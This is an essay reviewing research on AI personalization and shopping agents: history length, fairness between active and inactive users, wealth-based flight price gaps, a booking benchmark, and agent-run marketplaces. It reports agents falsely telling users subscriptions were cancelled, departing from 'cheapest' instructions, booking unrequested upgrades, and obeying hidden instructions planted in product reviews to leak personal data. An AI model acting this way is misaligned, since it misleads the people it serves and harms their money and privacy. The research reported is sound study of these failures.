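### A shortened history is not a light user

All these history-length curves come from shortening the same people's records. This isolates the effect of the data, as in the studies of digital twins, but a heavy user with most of her records deleted may still have different tastes and needs from someone who has used the service twice.

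Some of the tests also leave out light users. For a set of long writing tasks, Sui and colleagues chose the users with the longest histories, who averaged 1,291 records each in the abstract-writing task. Yang and colleagues kept only people who had interacted with at least five products or videos on each of the previous 30 days.

*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) reports separate results for different kinds of viewers on a streaming service. The ranking of the methods reversed for "explorers", whose recent viewing differs from their earlier habits. An average over all viewers would have hidden this reversal. However, the study groups viewers by how their viewing changes, not by how much data the service holds on them.

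The study also found that profiles written by a language model led to recommendations that covered about 80% less of the catalogue than those from a simpler method that averages a person's past viewing. Each viewer's list was slightly more varied, but different viewers' lists were much more alike, which resembles the stereotyping in the digital twins.

### Active and inactive users of recommender systems

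Direct comparisons of heavy and light users are easier to find in older research on recommender systems, the software that suggests products or films. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and Fu (2021) divided users by activity and found that the small active group got much better recommendations than the inactive majority. *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), a survey of the field, gives an example from an online shop, where three quite different recommendation models all served the most active 5% of users significantly better than the other 95%.

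The survey's explanation is that active users dominate the models. An inactive user then has a short record and also a model whose starting assumptions fit them poorly. Shortening one person's history in a LaMP test can't reveal the second problem, because the shared model stays the same.

Another survey, *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), points out that active users unsurprisingly get better recommendations, since the system has more information about them, and that this difference may not by itself make a system unfair. Fairness also depends on why the other users are less active. Someone who rarely watches films has little reason to complain about mediocre suggestions, but the survey notes that some groups may have had fewer opportunities to use a system.

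Poor service may cause thin records as well as result from them, because people who get bad recommendations have less reason to come back. The gap between active and inactive users reflects both effects, so it may overstate the effect of missing data alone. A useful test would cut heavy users' histories to the length of light users' and then compare the two groups. Any remaining gap would have to come from something other than the amount of data.

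The size of the gap also depends on how researchers define the groups. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) repeated an earlier study with different data, models and groupings, and found that how well a proposed correction worked depended heavily on how the advantaged group was defined. *Efficient and Responsible Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes users with sparse data from "weak" users, whom the system serves badly. It found far fewer weak users than users with sparse data, though the difference varied widely between models. Many people with little data on file therefore get decent recommendations, presumably because their tastes are common or easy to infer from a few choices.

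That study also shows why narrowing the gap is a poor goal on its own. One existing fairness method narrowed it partly by making recommendations worse for the people who had been well served. Li and colleagues' correction narrowed the gap and also improved recommendations overall.

All of this evidence comes from systems that rank items. It may not carry over to a personal agent, which can read a sentence from the user or ask her a question, and which starts with a language model's broad knowledge of people. But an agent also learns from whoever uses it most, so it could develop the same bias towards active users.

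### What simulated users hide

Recommender research uses real people's clicks and purchases, but many tests of personalized language models use invented people and have another model judge the results. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used real people instead. They collected 550 conversations from 50 users, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and paid annotators to judge three stages of personalization.

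In the first stage, a model reads old conversations and lists lasting facts about the user. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone is learning French from one request for a translation. In another 16%, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user. For example, it concluded that a user had five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it.

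Synthetic conversations make this stage too easy because their writers usually include the user's preferences for the model to find. People have real conversations for other reasons. Many WildChat users talk only about coding, so even a long history may contain little about how they'd like to travel or spend money. Zhang and colleagues also identified users by internet address, so some "users" may be several people in one household. A personal agent on a shared phone would face the same problem.

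In the second stage, annotators and models decided which facts should influence the answer to a new request. Each annotator judged about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models chose 40–60%. One untrained model considered "the user is creative" relevant to a simple factual question. Agreement averaged 0.60 among the models and 0.43 among the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between models and people was only 0.30. A researcher who compared models only with one another would miss this disagreement and conclude that the selection was reliable.

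In the third stage, the models wrote one answer using only facts that most annotators had judged relevant, and one without those facts. Annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers as no better than the generic ones. Even for the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the personalized answers scored only slightly better on average. Every model used as a judge rated the personalized answers higher than the annotators did. Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned the user's details, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions didn't affect the annotators' ratings.

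A system with more data about a user has more details to mention, so a judge that rewards such mentions will give it higher scores even when its answers are no more useful. This weakens some of the evidence for the value of a long history. Su and colleagues' curve could have this problem, because a language model scores LaMP-QA. The tests that use film tags, news categories and star ratings don't, because real people supplied the correct answers.

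Another limit is that the annotators were strangers judging what would suit someone else, and their ratings agreed only modestly. They could spot a claim that the conversation didn't support, but they couldn't know which details the user would have liked to see in an answer. A user might value a small adjustment that a stranger wouldn't notice, or dislike one that seemed harmless. Zhang and colleagues accept that the person receiving the personalized answer should ideally judge it.

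## Experiments in which more personal data made agents less faithful

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as agents that recommended flights. The agents could find out how rich each user was, and some recommended more expensive flights to rich users who had asked for the cheapest one.

Few studies have directly tested the second link in the argument, from better prediction to more faithful action. According to *Know It, Act on It* (2026), earlier benchmarks didn't check both whether a model remembers a particular preference and whether it acts on it.

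### One request from 32 versions of Alex

The researchers, at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, invented 32 users, all called Alex. Each Alex is either rich or poor, and their job, health, recent life and neighbourhood each take one of two forms. Every combination occurs once, so each of the 16 rich users has a poor counterpart who differs only in finances.

The agent helps Alex choose a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan, or a doctoral programme in computer science. Each category has 200 options with fixed prices, and the flights cost between $91 and $883. The agent has to search the list and recommend five options. It can also read Alex's profile or emails, but doesn't have to.

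Alex makes one of four requests. For flights, these are to find a flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, or a flight under $200. Priyanshu and colleagues combined the users, requests and purchases with 14 levels of access to personal data, which took about 325,000 runs. They measured

gap = average price recommended to rich users − average price recommended to poor users

where the price for each run is the mean of the five recommendations. No seller charges anyone more in this experiment, so the gap comes entirely from which options the agent puts on its list. These are some of the gaps when agents could look up the whole profile, averaged over the four requests:

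| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | unreliable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to rich users in every category where they gave usable answers. Some answers were unusable because some models, mostly Gemini ones, invented options that weren't on the list.

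Nobody had told these agents to favour expensive options. In a different experiment, described in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, some models also pushed wealthier-sounding users towards more expensive options, but the company's instructions had given them an incentive to sell sponsored flights.

Access to Alex's financial data doesn't by itself explain the flight gap. GPT-5-nano looked up the data in 87% of runs but had a gap of only $13, while Qwen3.5-9B looked it up in 95% of runs and had a gap of $138.

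The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. This is a reasonable caution, since a company can add instructions and checks that a bare model lacks.

The agents also changed their recommendations much more for rich users than for poor ones. When the user was rich, agents with personal data recommended flights that cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about Alex. When the user was poor, the recommended flights cost $51 less. The recommended insurance plans cost $172 a month more when the user was rich and $14 a month less when the user was poor. When Alex stated no preference about price, recommendations to rich users rose by about 36 percentile points in the price ranking, while those to poor users fell by about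 two, which could be chance. An agent with no data on Alex therefore gave roughly the recommendations that a poor user would get.

### Would a rich traveller want the better seat?

Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation", meaning that the access that makes an agent useful also lets it work against its user. That description is debatable for the flight request. Rich people tend to pay more for direct flights and better seats, and many would be annoyed to get five budget connections. The agent may be adjusting its guess towards what rich people usually choose, which could improve its recommendations on average while serving thrifty rich people worse.

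The experiment can't show whether the agent judged Alex's taste in seats correctly, because Alex has no such taste, only a profile and a request. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that higher prices might suit some rich users, and they base their strongest claim on cases where the user gave a clear instruction.

The cheapest flight is the same for everyone, so an agent asked for it should give rich and poor users the same recommendation. Among users who asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

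Gemini's $208 gap is the difference between the average fares it recommended to rich and poor users, although the paper's discussion describes it as the excess over the cheapest option. The cheapest fare was $91, and recommendations averaged $245 above that for rich users and $37 above it for poor users. Some excess was unavoidable because the agent had to name five flights, but it could have been small, since the $200 limit was set so that about a quarter of the flights, some 50, cost less.

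Priyanshu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks Alex can comfortably afford. They found that agents rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else and usually offered the expensive flight without mentioning the cheaper one, which makes the failure worse. An agent that offered the $91 flight and added that a direct one cost more would have followed the instruction and still used what it knew, much as Ana's agent could have mentioned the night train.

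Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest flight gap overall, an average of $198 over four requests, but it wasn't necessarily the least faithful agent. Its gap was $20 when asked for the cheapest flight and presumably close to zero when asked for flights under $200, as it was for most of the capable models. If those figures come from the same runs, its gap on the other two requests must have averaged nearly $390. So Opus relied heavily on Alex's wealth when the request left room for interpretation and mostly ignored it otherwise. Most of Opus's behaviour could be good or bad service, depending on who Alex is. Gemini's behaviour is clearly unfaithful, because its gap was larger when asked for the cheapest flight than its average over all requests.

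The $200 limit nearly eliminated the price gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini. This is partly because flights between $91 and $200 can't differ in price by more than $109. A number also leaves the agent less room than "cheapest" does to reinterpret what the user meant.

### Two emails or ten

In some runs the agent had no profile and had to learn about Alex from an inbox of ten emails, two on each attribute. The subject lines were the same in every inbox, so the agent had to open the emails to learn anything. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, a rich Alex had $847,000 in capital gains, while a poor Alex had wages of $31,400.

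With subject lines alone, no model showed a significant gap. When the models could read two emails, the flight gap was $248 for Claude Opus 4.8, larger than with the full profile, and $175 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they could read all ten, the gaps fell to $59 and $91. This seems odd, because the agents treated users more differently when they had less data. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the first two emails concentrate the evidence of wealth and later ones dilute it. In 97% of runs limited to two emails, Gemini opened both of the financial ones.

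The dilution probably comes from the way they built the inboxes. Suppose an agent judges how rich Alex is by averaging the impressions it gets from the emails it has read, starting with the two about finances. The other emails also hint at wealth. One version has Alex buying a second property, and another has Alex seeking help to avoid eviction. But because every combination of attributes occurs once, these hints are the same on average for rich and poor users. They count in the agent's average without adding to the difference between the groups, so after *m* emails

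gap = (2/*m*) × (gap after two emails)

This simple rule comes close to the gaps for both of the larger Claude models:

| Emails the agent could read | Opus 4.8, actual | Opus 4.8, by the rule | Sonnet 5, actual | Sonnet 5, by the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $248 | – | $220 | – |
| 4 | $122 | $124 | $115 | $110 |
| 6 | $111 | $83 | $79 | $73 |
| 8 | $67 | $62 | $66 | $55 |
| 10 | $59 | $50 | $55 | $44 |

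Gemini's gap fell more slowly than the rule predicts, and Qwen3.5-35B's didn't fall at all.

In real inboxes, these facts are usually consistent with each other. Someone with $847,000 in capital gains rarely gets eviction notices, so further emails would tend to confirm that she was rich, and the gap might stay near $248 however much the agent read. The result is therefore poor evidence that access to a whole inbox is safer than access to a few emails, and better evidence that an agent needs little data before it starts to treat someone differently. When a new user connects her mail, the agent could start treating her as rich within two messages.

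### Hiding one fact about the user

Users who dislike this might block the agent from seeing their finances. In the experiment, doing so cut the flight gap from $198 to $4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from $177 to $17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the design nearly guaranteed this result. Rich and poor users matched on everything else, so once their finances were hidden, the agent couldn't tell the two groups apart. Outside the experiment, a person's job and postcode would reveal a lot about their finances, so hiding a bank balance would probably help much less.

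For the same reason, the experiment can't show that agents work out Alex's wealth from other attributes after a block, though Priyanshu and colleagues partly interpret their results that way. They are right that agents are likely to do this with real data.

Blocking data can also widen the gap. When agents couldn't see Alex's job, it grew in 12 of the 13 models, for both flights and insurance. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. This is probably the same averaging as with the emails, since Alex's finances count for more when there is one fewer attribute to consider. Blocking health information had no such consistent effect, and it slightly reduced the flight gap for most models. A user who hides one category of data to avoid profiling may therefore make the agent rely more on the remaining data.

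Hiding relevant facts can also make an agent's advice worse. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Thin Evidence, Thick Priors*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, how much of an investor's money to put into shares. When the model had eight facts about the investor's finances, its advice to two people with the same finances but different identities differed by 4.78 percentage points on average. When it had none, the difference was 10.34 points, and the model invented incomes and debts to justify its advice. Telling it only how much risk the investor would accept reduced the difference about as much as giving it two to seven general facts.

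Extra data therefore led the flight agents to depart from the request but kept the investment adviser closer to the investor's circumstances. Someone's finances are relevant to how much she should invest in shares but not to which flight is cheapest. Holding more personal data would do little to make an agent less faithful if it could reliably tell which data was relevant to a request.

### Personal details where they don't belong

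Models are often bad at telling whether a stored preference is relevant to a request. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people given a request and an unrelated stored preference correctly ignored the preference 86% of the time, while models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a gift for a cat, and stored preferences for lively reunions pushed the answer towards a party.

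In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a test called PRISK to measure three ways personal data can make a model less faithful: bringing up irrelevant personal details, leaving out useful suggestions because of who is asking, and siding with the user when it should stay neutral or disagree. They gave 13 models the same questions with no personal data, with a profile of ten attributes, with memories of past conversations, or with both the profile and the memories.

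They report average "degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These figures are easy to misread as error rates. They are falls in points on scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The averages for the 13 models were roughly:

| What the score rewards | No personal data | Profile and memories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 54 |
| Including suggestions useful to the user | 81 | 40 |
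| Not leaning towards the user's views | 87 | 25 |

The fall in the first row is less alarming than it looks. A model with no personal data has no personal details to mention, so it almost has to score 100. The 54 is equivalent to about 3.2 on the 1-to-5 scale that another model used for its ratings. Mentioning someone's job in an answer about arithmetic is annoying but may do no harm. Wang and colleagues found that profiles reduced models' accuracy on factual and mathematical questions by at most 4.3%.

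The loss of useful suggestions is more serious. For each of 100 requests for advice, Wang and colleagues pooled the models' suggestions, about 20 per request, and marked which ones would help each of 50 invented people. With no personal data, the models included 81% of a person's useful suggestions, but with a profile and memories they included only 40%. The suggestions they left out varied with traits such as gender, age and health. If an agent drops an option because of a user's age and doesn't tell her, she can't choose it. A short list isn't always bad, though, and an agent that books a hotel has to pick just one.

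To test whether the agent sided with the user, the researchers reversed the preference in the user's profile. The answer flipped in 94.8% of cases. If Ana asks which of two insurance plans is better value and gets the one she already liked, the agent has predicted her choice well but hasn't helped her make it. This is probably the clearest case in which knowing a person better makes an answer worse, because the user wanted information that didn't depend on her own opinion.

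Profiles, which are short summaries of who someone is, reduced faithfulness much more than memories of conversations did. When agents had both, the effect generally wasn't the sum of the two separate effects, and memories sometimes partly offset the profile's effect. So the harm doesn't grow steadily with the amount of data, and a short profile can cause most of it.

Irrelevant details were also easy to remove. When Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether they needed the personal data, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving such details out rose from 16 to 91. But a model can avoid mentioning someone's age and still let it affect the advice. The same step raised Haiku's score on missing suggestions only from 31 to 39.

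PRISK measures the harms of personal data but not its benefits. Wang and colleagues chose questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user, and wrote memories that were related to each question but didn't help answer it. A real history contains some useful records, so these scores don't show whether users with long histories are worse off overall. Six people checked a sample of the model-generated ratings and agreed with 84–90% of them. But for two of the three scores, they judged whether the rating and explanation seemed sound, which makes agreement more likely than if they had rated the answers themselves.

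Models do better when a stored preference comes with a label that says where it applies. In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) tested three models on 64 rewriting tasks. Some stored preferences contradicted the request, as when a user who generally likes a conversational style asks for a formal text. GPT-5.6-luna had no confirmed cases of failing the task and following the old preference, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 9.9% of cases. No model was confirmed to have applied a preference to a task it didn't cover. A typical preference began "For room relocation notices", which made it easy to see when it was relevant. Preferences that an agent infers from old emails don't have such labels.

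### Booking through a platform with its own interests

The agents in the studies above dealt only with their user. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on errands that also involve a booking platform, which tries to sell extras, collect unnecessary data or talk people out of cancelling. Each agent starts with a request, a dated list of the user's preferences and 12 private details, including a Social Security number and a health condition. Its standing instructions include taking the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements, sharing only what the service needs, and asking before sharing two particular details.

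An agent succeeds only if it books the right option, stays within its authority, protects the user's data and reports truthfully. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded 82% of the time, and the worst 2%. A simple program with fixed rules, given the same information, succeeded every time and asked no unnecessary questions. The models had all the data they needed, so predicting the user better wouldn't have fixed their failures.

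Even without pressure from the platform, the models booked the cheapest option 14% of the time when the user's recorded preferences ruled it out. They booked a more expensive, top-rated option 11% of the time, and an upgrade the user hadn't asked for 9% of the time. In 22% of these runs, the agent shared a detail that it should have asked the user about first, though the service nearly always needed that detail.

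Platforms could easily get the agents to disclose much more personal data. Adding two optional fields marked "recommended" to a form raised the share of runs in which the agent sent unnecessary details from 2.4% to 58%, and the share in which it sent something sensitive, such as the Social Security number, from 1.9% to 24%. When product reviews contained hidden instructions telling AI assistants to enter two personal details, at least one reached the provider in 41% of attempts.

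Here personal data harms users differently than in the flight experiment, because the agent can choose the right booking and still give away information it didn't need for the errand. An agent can't send a landlord a Social Security number it doesn't have, so users whose agents hold less data have some extra protection. This follows from the set-up, but Liu didn't measure it, because every agent had the same amount of data.

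Other pressures had little effect. Labelling an expensive option as sponsored and moving it to the top raised its bookings only from 11% to 12%. Adding an old preference that conflicted with the current one raised violations of the current one from 19% to 21%, which could be chance. The records were dated, and the models mostly followed the newer preference.

The models did worse when the user hadn't decided on a requirement. When the record showed that she wanted the agent to ask her about it, they asked in only 46% of runs.

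In Liu's experiment, agents tried to cancel subscriptions while the platform offered discounts and pauses to keep the customer. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance with a single sentence, the agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. When she wanted the same thing but had only asked to cancel, they accepted an offer or a pause 168 times, nearly all of them in runs with three of the models. Obstruction by the platform also led some agents to misreport the outcome. In 184 of the 440 obstructed cancellations that failed, the agent told the user that the subscription had been cancelled.

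Liu tried a filter that removed promotional labels, reviews and optional fields from what the agent saw. With one model, this cut the share of runs in which the agent sent unnecessary details from 8.8% to 0.3%, but overall success rose by only five points, because a filter can't make an agent ask for permission. A checklist of the user's rules raised success by nine points. These are open-weight models, many small enough to run on one machine, and the best closed models might do much better.

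### What invented users leave out

Tests with invented users can show whether an agent disobeyed a clear instruction, but not whether it guessed well when the instruction left it a choice, because no real person takes the flight or even looks at the seat.

The invented lives are also extreme. Most real users fall between $31,400 in wages and $847,000 in capital gains, and their mail is full of newsletters and receipts that give no clear sign of their wealth. The difference in treatment between two ordinary users is probably smaller than between a rich and a poor Alex, though no one has measured it.

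The flight and insurance agents made their recommendations after a single request. A real user could reply that the flights were too expensive, and an agent that remembered this might not repeat the mistake. Memory could also make the problem worse. If a rich user accepts a $336 flight because she doesn't know about the $91 one, the agent may later treat her choice as evidence that she prefers expensive flights, even though she was following its recommendation.

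Meta's and OpenAI's agents ask for approval before they buy something, which would stop some of these errors. But an approval screen usually shows the price of the chosen flight, and the user can't compare it with flights the agent left off the list. How often people would notice depends on how carefully they check, and we can't estimate that from Liu's scripted user, who always answers correctly and never gets tired.

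## What happened when agents acted for real people

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Unlike the 32 versions of Alex, these people owned the snowboards and broken bicycles their agents sold, and had to hand them over. Trials like this can test the third link in the argument, that differences between agents lead to unequal outcomes for their users.

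### A market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. One man wanted his to talk like an exasperated cowboy. The answers shaped each agent's instructions. Each participant got a $100 budget, and the agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Anthropic's Slack without consulting anyone.

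Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, with the same people and the same interviews. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

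Chance decided who got the weaker model, so Anthropic could compare the same people and the same items under both.

- People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku.
- An item sold for $2.68 more when the seller had Opus.
- An item cost $2.45 less when the buyer had Opus.

These differences aren't trivial, given that the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The 69 participants made 186 deals, so on average each person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that rate, having the weaker model would cost someone about $14, plus the value to them of the deals it failed to make.

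Most of that money went to other participants. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, sellers would push prices up by $2.68 and buyers would push them down by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. So on price, a weak agent costs its user money mainly when other people have stronger agents.

Opus users may also have taken deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made, without adding much to the total. The four markets produced 782 deals. Unless the second all-Opus market had more than 224 of them, the two mixed markets averaged at least as many deals as the real one.

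The price estimates could be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed sales and, as Anthropic points out, Opus may have found better opportunities. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is larger but harder to interpret, because the averages cover different items. If a weaker buyer adds $2.45 to the price of a given item, more than half of the difference must come from something else, such as which items sold.

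### Losses that people didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (very unfair to one side) to 7 (very unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were more satisfied with the deals Opus had made for them, by 0.2 points out of 7, but that difference could be due to chance.

The fairness scores may not be very informative. If one end of the scale meant that the deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, a strong agent would shift the rating one way when it sold and the other way when it bought. The average would stay close to 4 even if everyone could see who got the better deal.

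A better test is how people ranked what they ended up with in each market. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the Opus result while 11 preferred the Haiku result. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. It is therefore safer to conclude that people with the weaker model didn't reliably notice their disadvantage than to conclude, as Anthropic does, that they didn't seem to notice it.

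Still, these participants had a better chance of noticing than most users will, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. Someone who sells a bike through an agent normally sees only one price and cannot know that another agent would have got $27 more.

This matters if, as Krier expects, people protect themselves by switching to better agents. Competition can drive out agents that users recognize as bad, but it has less effect on an agent that gets a slightly worse price every time.

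These people also cared about things other than price. One participant told Claude that he would be dealing with coworkers and wanted to seem nice, "not a haggler". His agent may have served him faithfully even if it sold something for a few dollars less than it could have. Others told their agents to bargain hard. Anthropic's price figures count every extra dollar as a gain for the seller, regardless of the seller's instructions.

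### The snowboard he already owned

One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it a little uncanny that Claude had "such an accurate model of someone's preferences" after so short an interview. The user presumably had little use for a second board, but a test of how well an agent predicts taste would count the purchase as a success, because he had once chosen the same board himself.

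The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he already owned the snowboard. A long purchase history might have shown this, so more data could have helped. Asking him would have worked just as well, but the rules didn't allow the agent to ask questions after the interview. He might also have avoided the problem by mentioning the snowboard in the interview, though people don't usually list what they own when asked what they'd like to buy.

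Agents that know little can also make things up. When one employee's agent offered a day with her dog, the other side's agent apologized for a late reply and said life had been busy with "moving into my new place". Anthropic describes details like this as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day out went ahead and nobody seems to have minded. But an invented house move could cause real trouble with a landlord or an insurer, and the user might never find out that the agent had mentioned it.

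### Writing the instructions

In Project Deal, an interviewer asked people what they wanted. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, people wrote their agents' instructions themselves. Everyone wrote two sets, one for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide between them. If the agents didn't agree, neither side got any of it. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could test their drafts in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won.

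All participants had the same goal and the same facts about the car, yet the agents' results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. If every agent had pursued the goal as well as the model could, the results should have been similar.

The most detailed figures come from eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated shoppers and cites the study to promote them. It reports that 299 people wrote instructions and 304 took part in the human comparison. The variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents, so the standard deviation was only about 8% higher. The bigger change was in equal splits of the money, which people agreed to in about 35% of deals and agents in about 14%.

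Each agent negotiated with many others, so the researchers could separate the effect of a set of instructions from that of its opponents. In simplified form,

seller's share = overall average + effect of the seller's author + effect of the buyer's author + remainder

According to eLLMo, differences between the people who wrote the two agents' instructions account for about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the money. The rest includes chance in the model's output and anything specific to a pairing. Imas and colleagues report that numerical summaries of the instruction text explain 63% of the variation, while the writers' measured characteristics, which included demographics, personality and attitudes to risk, explain about 17%. The agents had no access to these characteristics, which could therefore affect the outcome only through what people wrote.

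Agents instructed by women got better results as sellers than agents instructed by men, although women did worse than men when they negotiated as sellers themselves.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency", and they suggest it could become a new source of inequality. There is strong evidence that instructions matter, but weaker evidence that people have a stable skill at writing them, because each person submitted only one set per role. The differences between people's results therefore include the luck of a particular draft, and the rankings might have changed a lot if the same people had written new instructions a month later. The link with personality suggests that some of the difference would last, but 17% is a fairly small share. People also instructed buyers better than sellers, so the skill may not carry over well from one task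 to another.

If such a skill exists, it matters most to users with little data, because an agent with no history depends on what its user tells it. Castro and colleagues' model assumed that everyone finds it equally hard to explain what they want. If that is wrong, a new user who writes clearly might do nearly as well as someone with years of records, while a new user who writes badly would have neither a history nor good instructions for the agent to use. The car experiment can't test this because its agents had no personal history.

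### Why style didn't matter in one market and authorship did in the other

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to negotiate aggressively. These instructions made no significant difference to whether items sold or to what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Anthropic calls its result "somewhat in tension" with that of Imas and colleagues.

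Much of the tension arises because the studies measured different things. Anthropic tested only whether the instructions asked for aggression. In the car experiment, the author effect covers everything a person wrote, including when to make the first offer, how fast to concede and when to walk away. Aggression could be useless on average even if these other choices mattered a great deal. It can even backfire. MIT Sloan describes a February 2025 negotiation competition in which participants wrote prompts for their agents. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though many participants had expected ruthless ones to win.

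Claude's interviews probably also made differences in people's skill matter less. Participants in Project Deal only had to answer Claude's questions and didn't need to know how to write a negotiating strategy. The car experiment asked each person for a complete "strategic playbook", so people who were worse at writing one had weaker agents. If this explanation is right, a good interview could make up for much of the difference in machine fluency, but neither study compared the two methods directly.

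In Project Deal, what people told their agents affected prices through the numbers they gave. Higher asking prices account for nearly all of the extra $6. The car experiment fixed everyone's alternatives in advance, so almost nothing but strategy could vary.

Project Deal was also too small to rule out an effect of style. Using aggressive instructions was associated with an estimated 5.2-point increase in the chance of selling an item, and having Opus as the seller's agent with a 6.6-point increase, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Participants chose their own style, so aggressive sellers may have differed in other ways.

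A better model helps a user get a better price when the other side doesn't have it, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about models as well. In Project Deal the model mattered more than the instructions, whereas Imas and colleagues found that better models made "not much of a difference". But the agents in the car experiment all ran on the same model, and upgrading both sides together may hardly change how they divide the money. If everyone in Project Deal had switched to Opus, prices would have moved by only 23 cents.

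### Gains that reach people who don't use an agent

In many negotiations, unlike haggling over a single price, both sides can gain, so a good agent might help people other than its own user. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three over nine turns. The chips were worth different amounts to different players. Each group's score was its total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. In an earlier study, groups without AI averaged 0.537.

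Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
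| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's score | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Joint gain per accepted offer, made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted offer, made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

People preferred the Advisor, but groups did best when they could use the Delegate. The gain of 0.084 could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to a "human filter": people ignored the AI's suggestions or made them more cautious. Players did reduce some trades, and with the Coach they kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time.

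This doesn't fully explain why the Delegate did better than the Advisor. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer submitted it unchanged 71% of the time, and accepted offers made with the Advisor were about as good and as numerous as the Delegate's. The larger difference was in the offers people made on their own, which were better in Delegate games. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the AI took more than ten seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider the Advisor's or Coach's comments.

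People who never used the Delegate for an offer seemed to benefit from it too. Their individual scores averaged 0.218, compared with 0.179 for players in groups without AI, a difference of 21.6%. Players who delegated averaged slightly less, at 0.201. A plausible reason is that people tend to propose small, even swaps, while the AI proposed larger trades that left more for both sides.

The 21.6% figure is only suggestive, because it isn't statistically significant after correction and these players, who had chosen not to delegate, may have been better at the game. Players who ignored the Advisor did no better than the groups without AI, although just as many good AI offers were in circulation. Zhu and colleagues take this as a strong sign that self-selection explains at least part of the gain.

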